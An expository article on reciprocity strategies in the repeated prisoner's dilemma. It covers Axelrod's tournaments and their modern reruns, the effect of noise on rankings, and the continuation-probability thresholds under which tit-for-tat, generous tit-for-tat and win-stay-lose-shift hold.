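# Reciprocity strategies and their environments: tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift from Axelrod's tournaments to noisy populations

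## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the rules compared

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players choose, round after round, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Economists, biologists and computer scientists use it to study direct reciprocity, in which one party gives something up to help another because the two will meet again and the help may be returned. A strategy, or rule, specifies what to do after any history of play. The best-known is tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Two later strategies are generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which sometimes cooperates after the partner defects, and win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS), which repeats its last move if it scored well and switches if it scored badly. How the three compare depends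 heavily on the setting.

### The game

The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately, each of whom gains by testifying against the other. In the abstract version each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, and the two choices together fix the payoffs. Axelrod's numbers are the usual ones:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
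| **Player defects** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does, yet two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod gives the example of two industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would gain from free trade, but each does better keeping its own barrier, whatever the other does.

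The standard definition also requires that 2R exceed T + S. Otherwise, the players could escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's payoffs, turn-taking earns each player an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) also studies games in which T + S exceeds 2R, so a pair does best by alternating. In those games, a high rate of mutual cooperation does not mean that the players are doing as well as they can.

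Much of the theory uses a simpler special case, the donation game. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, with b larger than c, while defecting changes neither player's payoff. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they are 3, 2, 0 and −1. These payoffs satisfy R + P = T + S, a property given by LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whether or not the partner cooperates, so the player's total depends only on how often each side cooperated, not on how often they cooperated in the same round. Axelrod's payoffs lack this property, since R + P is 4 and T + S is 5. With his payoffs, cooperating loses a player 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. A formula derived for the donation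 game may therefore fail for Axelrod's payoffs, even though both games are prisoner's dilemmas.

### Repetition and mistakes

Repeating the game does not by itself remove the reason to defect. If both players know which round is the last, neither gains by cooperating in it, because there are no later rounds to influence. Both can foresee defection in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it either, and Axelrod extends this argument back to the first move.

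Modelers avoid this by leaving the end uncertain. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability or, by many writers, the shadow of the future. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is ten when δ is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99 (García and Traulsen 2025, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*). The relevant probability is that the same two players meet again, because in a large group where partners change at random, games may go on for a long time while any particular pair rarely meets twice. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, therefore separate the chance of another interaction somewhere in the population from the chance that a given pair will play again. Others take the limit of infinitely many rounds and compare average payoffs per round.

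Players also slip, making the opposite move to the one they intended. The error rate ε is the probability of a slip. If a rule calls for cooperation with probability p, the player actually cooperates with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). At an error rate of 1 per cent, a player who always intends to cooperate does so 99 times in 100, and one who always intends to defect cooperates once in 100. In a perception error, a player mistakes the partner's cooperation for defection. Players agree on what happened after a slip but not after a perception error, when each may think the other defected first.

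### The rules

A memory-one strategy bases each move only on the previous round. That round had one of four outcomes, CC, CD, DC or DD, with the player's own move written first, so four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome, describe the whole strategy.

| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC (always cooperate) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALLD (always defect) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
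| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GTFT | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| WSLS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules in the first four rows respond only to the partner's last move, so their entries for CC and DC are equal, as are those for CD and DD. Such rules are called reactive strategies. GTFT is TFT with a fixed probability q of cooperating after the partner defects. The right value of q depends on the payoffs. For the donation game, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) sets q at 1 − c/b, or two thirds when b is 3 and c is 1.

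WSLS needs both players' last moves, because the player's payoff depends on both. Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg (2007), in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*, describe it as repeating a move whose payoff met an aspiration level and changing otherwise. If that level is anywhere between P and R, the four numbers follow. After CC the player has earned R and stays with C; after CD it has earned S and shifts to D; after DC it has earned T and stays with D; and after DD it has earned P and shifts to C. WSLS therefore cooperates exactly when the two players made the same move in the last round. Researchers also call the rule Pavlov, as Nowak and Sigmund do in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift…* (1993).

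Grim cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. It differs from WSLS only in the last entry, which determines whether a pair ever tries cooperating again after mutual defection.

The four numbers cannot describe tit-for-two-tats, a rule that retaliates only after two defections in a row. They also leave out the opening move, when there is no last round to respond to. If mistakes happen and the game is long enough, the opening hardly affects the average payoff. Without mistakes, it can affect payoffs for the whole game, as Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) point out for memory-one rules in general in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*. Two players with TFT's four numbers earn 3 a round throughout the game if both open with C, but 1 a round if both open with D. In the examples below, every rule except ALLD opens with C.

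### Ten rounds against a cooperator and a defector

If each of the three main rules, TFT, GTFT and WSLS, plays ten rounds with ALLC and nobody makes a mistake, every round is CC and both players finish with 30 points. The three rules behave identically here, but a single accidental defection against ALLC would distinguish WSLS from the other two. TFT and GTFT would return to cooperating in the next round, while WSLS would keep defecting because it had just earned 5 points.

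Ten rounds with ALLD bring out the differences at once. Let GTFT forgive with probability q = 1/3.

| Rule | Moves against ALLD | Rule's score | ALLD's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | C D D D D D D D D D | 9 | 14 |
| GTFT | C, then C one time in three | 6 on average | 26 on average |
| WSLS | C D C D C D C D C D | 5 | 30 |

Against ALLD, TFT loses only the first round, because it defects from then on. Each time GTFT forgives a defection, it scores one point less and ALLD scores four more. WSLS does worst because it shifts to D after the sucker's payoff and back to C after the punishment payoff, so ALLD exploits it every other round. With these payoffs, ALLD scores 30 points against WSLS, as much as each of two steady cooperators would earn.

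TFT does better than the other two here but still loses the match. It can at best draw, because it never defects more often than its partner. It can score highly with cooperative partners while limiting its losses to the rest, and how much this helps depends on who the partners are.

### Tournament scores and success in a population

In a round robin, every entry plays every other entry, and the highest total wins. With one copy each of TFT, GTFT, WSLS and ALLD and ten rounds to a match, ALLD comes first with 70 points, followed by TFT with 69, GTFT with 66 and WSLS with 65. If Grim is added, ALLD falls to last place with 84, while TFT and Grim share first with 99. The results of the earlier matches stay the same, but TFT, GTFT and WSLS each earn 30 points against Grim, while ALLD earns 14.

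A round robin counts each entry once and then stops. In a population, rules that earn more gain users, either through reproduction or because people copy what works, and the new proportions change what every rule earns next. A rule's average payoff therefore depends on how common it and its rivals are, which is called frequency dependence. A population of four players, some using TFT and the others ALLD, is enough to show this. Each player plays ten rounds against each of the other three, and the table gives average points per match.

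| TFT players among the four | Average for TFT | Average for ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 23 | 14 |

A lone TFT player earns less than the defectors around it. With a second TFT player to cooperate with, it earns more.

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a rule that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. The classical test assumes a very large population, in which a newcomer meets almost only users of the established rule. The established rule passes if it earns more against itself than the newcomer earns against it. If those earnings are equal, the established rule must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. ALLD passes against TFT, since a defector earns 10 against another defector and a TFT player earns 9. TFT also passes against ALLD, by 30 to 14, so the test does not determine which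 of the two a population will end up with. TFT fails against ALLC because, without mistakes, the two rules earn 30 in every pairing, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance.

Chance plays a large part in small populations, and the Moran process is the usual way to model it. At each step the model picks one player to copy, with odds in proportion to payoff, and the copy replaces a player picked at random, so the population stays the same size. In a population of one TFT player and three defectors, the four average payoffs add up to 43, of which TFT has 9, so the model copies TFT with probability 9/43. The copy replaces a defector three times in four. The number of TFT players therefore has about a 16 per cent chance of rising and a 20 per cent chance of falling, and otherwise stays at one.

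The odds of the first step thus favour the defectors, but those of later steps favour TFT. To combine them, divide ALLD's payoff by TFT's in each row of the table, which gives r₁ = 1.26, r₂ = 0.79 and r₃ = 0.61. The method in Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues' *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* then gives the probability that a single TFT player's rule ends up taking over the whole population:

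ρ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂r₃) ≈ 0.259

If payoffs made no difference, each of the four players would have a 0.25 chance of taking over. Selection thus slightly favours TFT replacing ALLD, even though ALLD passes the classical test of stability. Nowak and colleagues therefore propose a separate standard for finite populations. A rule is stable in a population of N if a lone newcomer earns less than the established players and has less than a 1/N chance of taking over. ALLD meets the first requirement here but fails the second. Conversely, a rule that fails the classical test may pass this one if the population is small enough.

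In the example, payoffs have their full effect on who gets copied. In many models they have only a small influence, which theorists call weak selection. Many models also add mutation, in which a copy occasionally switches to another rule, so a rule that takes over can later be displaced.

Many other features of the example are arbitrary. The pairs play ten rounds, but a lower δ would give them two or three. One reciprocator starts among three defectors rather than thousands. Nobody makes a mistake, both players move at the same time, and TFT faces only one kind of rival. If TFT took over, the conditions that favoured it would also change, because an unconditional cooperator does just as well as TFT in a population made up entirely of TFT players.

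## Axelrod's tournaments and how the entrants shaped the winner

Axelrod's tournaments matched programs written by dozens of people against one another. For the first tournament, he invited professional game theorists and received fourteen entries from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and RANDOM, which cooperates or defects with equal chance. Each game lasted 200 moves, and Axelrod ran the round robin five times to make the averages more stable. Two players would earn 600 points each if they always cooperated and 200 each if they always defected. TFT came first with an average of 504.5 points. It was the shortest program in the field, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto.

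Axelrod then circulated a detailed analysis of the results and called for new entries, mostly through journals for users of small computers. As Axelrod (1980) reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 62 entrants could draw on the lessons of the first round. They came from six countries and ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Adding RANDOM brought the total to 63 rules. Each move had a 0.00346 chance of ending the game (δ of about 0.997), so nobody could plan for a known last move. Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves) and used them for every pair. These averaged 151 moves, so steady cooperation earned 453 points a game on average. Rapoport entered TFT again, nobody else did, and it won again, with 434.73 points to the runner-up's 433.88.

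Axelrod used these results to advise players not to envy a partner's score, never to defect first, to reciprocate defection as well as cooperation, and not to be too clever. He called a rule nice if it never defects first. In the first tournament, the eight nice entries took the top eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. In the second, fourteen of the top fifteen rules were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen. A rule that reciprocates is provocable, meaning it promptly retaliates against an unprovoked defection, and forgiving, meaning it lets cooperation resume afterwards. Grim, which James Friedman entered in the first tournament, is nice and provocable but never forgives. It finished seventh, 31 points behind TFT.

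### Winning the table without winning a match

The advice against envy rests on the fact that TFT can at best draw a match, as its match with ALLD showed. It loses only when the partner defects in the last round, too late for TFT to retaliate, and then by exactly 5 points. In one game of the first tournament, TFT lost 241 to 236 to Johann Joss's entry, which plays like TFT but defects one time in ten after the partner cooperates.

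The tournament table, however, ranked programs by points earned, not matches won. Friedman's Grim beat James Graaskamp's program by 307 points to 302 on average, whereas TFT drew with the same program at 597 each, earning 290 more points than Grim did by winning. TFT could lose narrowly to some opponents and still do well because it settled into long cooperation with so many others. This depended on the other programs, since no rule can earn 3 points a move from a partner that will not cooperate.

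### How a few opponents decided the order

The nice entries in the first tournament all scored about 600 points with one another, so their order depended on how they fared with the rest. Axelrod found that two of the other programs, which he called kingmakers, largely determined that order. The more important one, Leslie Downing's, estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate after each of its own moves, then chose whatever it expected to score the most points in the long run. Because it initially assumed that partners were unresponsive, it defected on the first two moves. TFT's replies led it to estimate that cooperating would score more, and TFT averaged 597 points a game with it. The second-place entry, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, scored 601 with it, and the other six nice entries scored between 158 and 309.

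TFT would have lost if Downing's program had not entered. With that program's matches removed from Axelrod's score table, Rudy Nydegger's entry comes first with an average of 509 points, followed by TFT with 498. Axelrod also identified three rules that would have beaten TFT's actual score of 504 if anyone had submitted them: tit-for-two-tats (532), a program called Look Ahead (520), and a version of Downing's program that began with more hopeful assumptions (542). He had sent tit-for-two-tats to prospective contestants as a sample program to show them the format.

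The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats in the second tournament, where it came 24th. The same rule now faced different opponents. Some entrants had concluded from the first report that forgiveness worked, and others that they could exploit forgiving programs. David Gladstein's Tester defected on the first move to test its partner's response. If the partner ever retaliated, Tester cooperated and then played TFT for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperated twice and then defected on every other move. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it never retaliated against Tester and earned about 225 points a game less with it than TFT did. Tester lowered the scores of forgiving entries but finished only 46th itself, because its opening defection lost it too many points against other programs.

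Axelrod measured this kind of influence with a stepwise regression, a statistical procedure that looks for the few variables that together best predict an outcome. Here the outcome was a rule's average score in the whole tournament, and the variables were its scores against particular opponents. Five opponents were enough:

predicted score = 120.0 + 0.202·S₆ + 0.198·S₃₀ + 0.110·S₃₅ + 0.072·S₄₆ + 0.086·S₂₇

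Each S is the rule's average score in a game with one opponent, and the subscript is that opponent's final rank. Number 46 is Tester and 27 is Tranquilizer, a program that built up cooperation for a dozen or more moves before mixing in defections. The formula accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in tournament scores. Tit-for-two-tats did as well as TFT with the first three opponents, but its losses to Tester lowered its predicted average by about 16 points (0.072 × 225) and its losses to Tranquilizer lowered it by about 5. Together, these losses explain 21 of the 27 points that separated it from TFT.

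The first three opponents in the formula were nice, so any nice rule earned the full 453 points with each of them. These three carry about three quarters of the total weight, so a program could secure most of its predicted score by never defecting first, provided that the field held plenty of programs like them. The weights do not give the number of such programs, because each of the five opponents represents a group with similar effects on the scores. They show that the table of 63 rules rested on far fewer than 63 independent tests.

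Axelrod used the five representatives to test how robust TFT's victory was. For each one, he recalculated the tournament as if the group behind it had been five times as large. He then did the same with the part of the scores that the formula left unexplained. TFT won five of these six hypothetical tournaments. It came second in the one that enlarged the group behind number 30, a program that modelled its partner from the outcome of the last round. Robert Leyland's entry, which had finished 49th in the real tournament, won that one. It began by cooperating and then tested how much it could defect without retaliation. Against number 30, it earned 90 points a game more than TFT did.

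### Running the second tournament again

The entries to the second tournament survive in a Fortran file at the University of Michigan, but the final code that Axelrod used to run them does not. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) adapted the file for modern compilers and linked it to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for such tournaments. This let them run the original functions instead of rewriting the strategies from old descriptions. Because many of the programs make random choices and Axelrod ran only five games per pair, Knight and colleagues repeated the whole tournament 25,000 times, using his five game lengths, to average out the effects of chance.

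TFT again had the best average, with 2.878 points a move, and won about 63 per cent of the runs. Its closest rival, Otto Borufsen of Norway's entry (file name k42r), averaged 2.861 and won about 31 per cent, and seven other entries shared the remainder. TFT therefore failed to win more than a third of the runs, and Axelrod's published table reports a single run. Borufsen's program, which came third in the original tournament, plays much like TFT but can escape from mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks how often the partner has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the partner looks random or very uncooperative.

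The ranking largely held up, although forty of the 63 rules changed places, usually by one to three positions. The large exception near the top was Danny Champion's entry, which fell from second to twelfth. Its surviving code contained a bug that could carry over a count of the partner's cooperative moves from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected the bug but could not establish whether it had affected the published result. The regression also held up, accounting for 95.7 per cent of the variance in the new scores.

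In the reruns, players cooperated on 75 per cent of moves on average, and only the rules in the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. The leading entries cooperated almost perfectly with one another. Knight and colleagues attribute this cooperation to the fact that entrants knew TFT had won the first tournament, so many of them wrote programs that resembled it or would cooperate with similar programs. In the second tournament, TFT earned close to 3 points a move against those programs.

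The first tournament is harder to check because its code is lost. Un peu de math's *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), a post on a mathematics blog, rebuilt the entries from Axelrod's published descriptions and ran the round robin 500 times. TFT came eighth, and Bernard Grofman's entry, fourth in the original, came first. After its opening moves, Grofman's program cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the last round, and otherwise cooperates with probability 2/7. Its four probabilities are 1, 2/7, 2/7 and 1, making it a forgiving variant of WSLS. The rankings may differ because the descriptions were imprecise, the original had too few repetitions or either version of the code had errors, so the reconstruction does not prove that Axelrod's ranking was wrong. The eight nice entries filled the top eight places in both versions, but in a different order.

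### New entrants, mistakes and a larger field

Knight and colleagues next asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more submissions. They took 209 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library that were not in the original field and added every combination of one to four of them, which made nearly 79 million tournaments.

| Outside strategies added | Tournaments | Won by TFT | Won by k42r | Won by an outsider |
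|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

These percentages count line-ups, with scores averaged over many repetitions, so they are not comparable with TFT's 63 per cent in the plain reruns, which reflects chance variation within one line-up. TFT's share falls as the number of newcomers rises to three, then recovers at four. Knight and colleagues report this but do not explain it. The more important result, in the last column, is that newcomers almost never won, even though the library held strategies that would beat TFT soundly in other line-ups. When newcomers did unseat TFT, the winner was nearly always another of Axelrod's entrants. This was possible because the gap was small. Borufsen's program trailed TFT by an average of 0.017 points a move, or about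 1.1 points summed over 63 opponents. Four newcomers could close that gap by each giving Borufsen's program about 0.27 points a move more than they gave TFT.

Mistakes change the rankings far more. At an error rate of 1 per cent, TFT dropped to 28th among the original 63 rules, because one accidental defection can start a long exchange of retaliation. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent. The new winner cooperated on 61 per cent of its moves and TFT on 70 per cent. Borufsen's program, which could escape such exchanges, stayed in the top ten. Knight and colleagues caution that this is not entirely fair to the entrants, many of whom would have built in some correction for errors if the rules had mentioned them. The comparison is still valid as a test of the programs as general rules, because anyone who copied TFT from the published results copied it without such a correction.

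They also enlarged the field. In one version, they added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, including GTFT with a forgiveness probability of 0.33. In another, they combined Axelrod's entries with the full library, for a total of 272 strategies, and ran the tournament without noise and at two error rates.

| Field | Error rate | TFT's rank | k42r's rank |
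|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's 63 | none | 1 | 2 |
| Axelrod's 63 | 1% | 28 | top 10 |
| With Stewart and Plotkin's strategies | none | 4 | 2 |
| 272 strategies | none | 57 | 16 |
| 272 strategies | 1% | 70 | 25 |
| 272 strategies | 5% | 69 | 21 |

In the tournament with Stewart and Plotkin's strategies, GTFT came third, just ahead of TFT, with 2.819 points a move to 2.812. Another generous rule, ZD-GTFT-2, came first. The cooperation rate was still about 73 per cent, close to the original level. GTFT's small lead over TFT therefore shows that some forgiveness helped in a cooperative field even without mistakes.

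The field of 272 strategies was less cooperative, at 63 per cent. Eleven of the top fifteen came from automated training, in which a computer adjusts a strategy over many trials to raise its score. They cooperated with other strong players and took advantage of weak ones, which neither TFT nor Axelrod's advice allows for. Knight and colleagues find that the trained strategies better fit a later list of properties, which permits a little envy and some cleverness. Adding noise to this field also helped some entries that had done poorly in 1980. Mark Batell's program, 47th in the original tournament, came fifth at an error rate of 1 per cent. Another, which Batell wrote with the psychologist Robyn Dawes, rose from 36th to third at 5 per cent. Their extra rules had gained them little in the original tournament, where most partners cooperated and no one made errors.

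### From "won here" to "a good general rule"

Axelrod had reasons to call TFT robust. It had won against two sets of entrants, and the second set knew its record and could prepare for it. It won five of his six reweighted tournaments, and it kept its lead when he simulated later rounds in which successful programs became more common. In the reruns of the second tournament, it was twice as likely to win as any other program, so luck did not produce its victory, and a few more submissions would probably not have prevented it. A player who expected to meet opponents much like Axelrod's, in long games without mistakes, would have had no clearly better choice among the 63 programs.

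But most of these tests keep the same programs. The reweighted tournaments changed the proportions of Axelrod's entrants but added no new behaviour, and four newcomers make up only 6 per cent of a field of 67. In the field of 272, where the original rules were less than a quarter of the entrants, TFT was no longer near the top. Knight (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, takes TFT's repeated wins among the original entrants as a sign of how well that field suited it, and concludes that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

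The larger field is not a neutral sample either, because it consists of whatever strategies contributors chose to add to a software library. Knight notes that it too covers only a small fraction of the possible strategies. So neither fifty-seventh place here nor first place in Axelrod's tournaments is TFT's true rank. Fifty-seventh is still respectable for so short a program, since it is in the top quarter of a field with many computer-optimised strategies. The results support the claim that TFT does fairly well in many repeated games of this kind, but not that it does best.

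Axelrod proved that when δ is high enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the partner plays, and he warned that the right amount of forgiveness depends on the environment. He also suggested that TFT succeeded partly because it was well known. Other programs could be ready for it because their authors expected to meet it, could recognise it easily and could see that they would not gain by exploiting it. TFT was already well known in the first tournament. Most entrants had received a description of a preliminary contest in which it came second, and many had set out to improve on it.

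## How likely another round must be for reciprocity to hold

In Axelrod's second tournament, the probability δ of another round was about 0.997, so a program that defected early gave its partner many rounds to retaliate. Reciprocity can survive in much shorter games, but how short depends on the payoffs and on how each strategy responds to a defection.

To find the limit for a rule, suppose that nobody makes mistakes and that the partner follows the rule. If a player can't earn more by departing from it, then two players who follow the rule are in a Nash equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing strategy alone. A payoff in the next round counts only if that round happens, so it is weighted by δ, a payoff in the round after that by δ², and so on. Steady cooperation is therefore worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

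### Tit-for-tat

Defecting against TFT earns T instead of R, a gain of 2 points with Axelrod's payoffs. TFT then defects in the next round. In that round the player can cooperate, which earns S and restores cooperation, or defect again and earn P. TFT responds only to the player's last move, so the player faces the same choice after each of its own defections. Axelrod uses this to show that no plan against TFT beats the best of three simple ones: always cooperating, alternating between D and C, and always defecting.

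| Plan against TFT | Value | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | R/(1 − δ) | 3.75 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Alternate D and C | (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) | 5.21 | 7.8 | 26.3 |
| Always defect | T + δP/(1 − δ) | 5.25 | 6.5 | 14 |

Alternating fails to beat cooperation when T + δS is at most R + δR, which means that δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S). Always defecting fails when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). TFT needs both conditions, so:

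δ ≥ the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S)

With Axelrod's payoffs, the two fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so TFT holds when the probability of another round is at least 2/3. At 2/3, a game lasts three rounds on average. Between 1/2 and 2/3, a player facing TFT would do worse by always defecting than by cooperating, but would do better by alternating between defection and cooperation.

In the donation game both fractions equal c/b. A player who cooperates with TFT gives up c now and gains b in the next round if there is one, so cooperating is worthwhile when δb exceeds c. This trade is the same whether the player has just cooperated or just defected, so all the plans break even at the same δ.

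Axelrod's parameter covers both the chance of meeting again and people's tendency to value a payoff less the longer they must wait for it. Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, point out that this discounting makes cooperation harder. If the chance of another round is 0.8 and players value next round's points at 0.8 of today's, the effective δ is 0.64, slightly less than TFT needs with Axelrod's payoffs.

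### Harsher and milder punishment

Grim never returns to cooperation, so alternating against it is pointless. After one defection, a player does best to keep defecting, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). The only remaining condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is δ ≥ 1/2 with Axelrod's payoffs.

No rule that opens with cooperation can hold at a lower δ than Grim. Against any such rule, ALLD earns T in the first round and at least P in every later one, while two players who follow the rule earn at most R a round. Axelrod uses this comparison to prove that every rule that cooperates first needs a high enough δ. With his payoffs, no punishment can protect cooperation that starts in the first round if the average game is shorter than two rounds.

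Generosity raises the threshold. GTFT punishes a defection only with probability 1 − q, so δ(1 − q) replaces δ in both of TFT's conditions, and GTFT's threshold is TFT's divided by 1 − q. With Axelrod's payoffs and q = 1/3, the threshold is exactly 1, so a player can exploit GTFT profitably in any game that might end. A low enough q prevents this if δ is above 2/3.

For the donation game, the condition becomes q ≤ 1 − c/(δb). *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) derives the same limit for large populations. When δ is 1, the limit equals Baek and colleagues' value for q, 1 − c/b. In games that end sooner, GTFT has to forgive less often. If b is 3 and c is 1, lowering δ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the limit on q from 2/3 to 1/3.

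### Win-stay-lose-shift

Suppose one of two WSLS players defects once and then follows the rule again. The defector earns T and stays with D, while the partner earns S and shifts to D. Both get P in the next round, shift together and resume cooperation. The defection has replaced R + δR with T + δP, so it does not pay if:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

Always defecting gives the same condition, because ALLD alternates between earning T and P against WSLS. With Axelrod's payoffs the threshold is 2/2, or 1. This explains the tie in the ten-round example, where ALLD took 30 points from WSLS, as many as a steady cooperator earns. If the game instead ends at random with δ = 0.9, it still lasts ten rounds on average, but ALLD's expected score rises to 31.1 because the game may stop after an odd number of rounds, when ALLD has earned T once more than P.

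*The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) states the requirement for WSLS as 2R > T + P. Axelrod's payoffs, the best known in the field, just miss it because both sides equal 6. Lowering T from 5 to 4.5 reduces the δ that WSLS needs to 0.75, while any increase in T makes the rule exploitable at every δ. A poor result for WSLS with Axelrod's payoffs is therefore weak evidence about how it would do with other payoffs.

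In the donation game, the threshold for WSLS is c/(b − c), which is the same as requiring b/c ≥ 1 + 1/δ. Since δ is below 1, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. When b/c is between 1 and 2, Nowak and Sigmund report that a variant of WSLS that returns to cooperation after mutual defection only with some probability does better. It punishes for longer on average, which makes it more like Grim.

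The table gives the lowest δ at which each rule holds.

| Payoffs | Grim | TFT | GTFT, q = 1/3 | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b/c = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | none | none |
| b/c = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | none |
| b/c = 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b/c = 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| b/c = 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Axelrod's payoffs | 0.50 | 0.67 | none | none |

When b/c is large, the choice of rule hardly affects how likely another round must be, but that choice determines whether cooperation can hold at all if the ratio is 2 or less.

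### Would a player carry out the threat?

These thresholds test only whether a player would defect first, not whether the partner would then want to retaliate. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if following the strategy remains the best choice after every history, including those the strategy would never produce.

TFT fails this stricter test. Suppose one of two TFT players has just defected while the other cooperated. If both keep following the rule, they take turns defecting, and the injured player earns T, S, T, S and so on. If the injured player ignores the defection and cooperates, both return to cooperation and earn R a round. With Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.9, retaliating is worth 26.3 points to the injured player and cooperating is worth 30. Retaliating is better only when δ is below (T − R)/(R − S), but TFT deters the initial defection only when δ is at least that high.

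Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all sixteen memory-one rules whose four entries are 0 or 1. They modelled two players who take turns learning the best reply to each other's current rule, and looked for rules that are best replies to themselves after every outcome of the last round. Only ALLD, Grim and WSLS qualified over a range of δ. TFT qualified only if R + P = T + S and δ = (T − R)/(R − S). The donation game always satisfies the first condition, so TFT qualifies there only at δ = c/b. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, report that a player learning against TFT is drawn to ALLC when δ is above that value and to ALLD when δ is below it.

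As long as nobody makes a mistake, two TFT players never have to retaliate, so the failure does not lower their payoffs. It matters once accidental defections occur. Grim's threat is credible by comparison, because after a defection each player expects the other to defect for good, which makes defecting the best reply.

### Known and unknown last rounds

All of this assumes that another round is always possible. If two TFT players play ten rounds of Axelrod's game, and both know the number, they earn 30 points each. A player who defects only in the tenth round earns 32, because the partner has no chance to retaliate. If both do this, they earn 28 each, and either could then get 30 by defecting from the ninth round on. If both do that, they earn 26 each, and either could get 28 by defecting from the eighth. Each time, the first player to defect a round earlier gains 2 points, but once the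 other follows, both have 2 fewer than before. This continues until both defect in all ten rounds and earn 10 points each.

The course-notes chapter *Repeated Games*, from MIT OpenCourseWare, gives the formal argument. Once both players are sure to defect on the last day, that day's payoff is fixed, as are the payoffs already earned, so neither affects their incentives on the second-last day, and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is defection throughout.

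*Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, applies the same argument outside the prisoner's dilemma, to Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox. In the paradox, a chain faces a possible competitor in each of twenty markets, one after another. Everyone knows that the chain will come to terms with the last entrant, so it has no reason to fight in the nineteenth market to deter that entrant, and by the same reasoning it has no reason to fight in any earlier market.

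With a constant δ, there is no known last round from which the players can reason backward. After fifty rounds at δ = 0.9, they can still expect ten more, so the threat of retaliation is as strong as it was at the start. But uncertainty about when the game will end is not enough by itself. If the game might stop at any time but both players know that it cannot go past round 100, they will defect in round 100 if they reach it. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

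A high δ at the start does not protect cooperation if everyone can see it falling. Axelrod gives the example of a manufacturer close to bankruptcy. Its best customers, who paid while they expected to need it again, begin to refuse payment and complain of defects or late delivery.

For cooperation to unravel, players must also reason this way and expect their partners to do the same. In the 200-move games of Axelrod's first tournament, any of the eight nice entries could have gained 2 points against each of the other seven by defecting on the last move, but none did. Whether cooperation breaks down before a known end depends on how far ahead the players think, as well as on the payoffs.

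### Many equilibria and no unique winner

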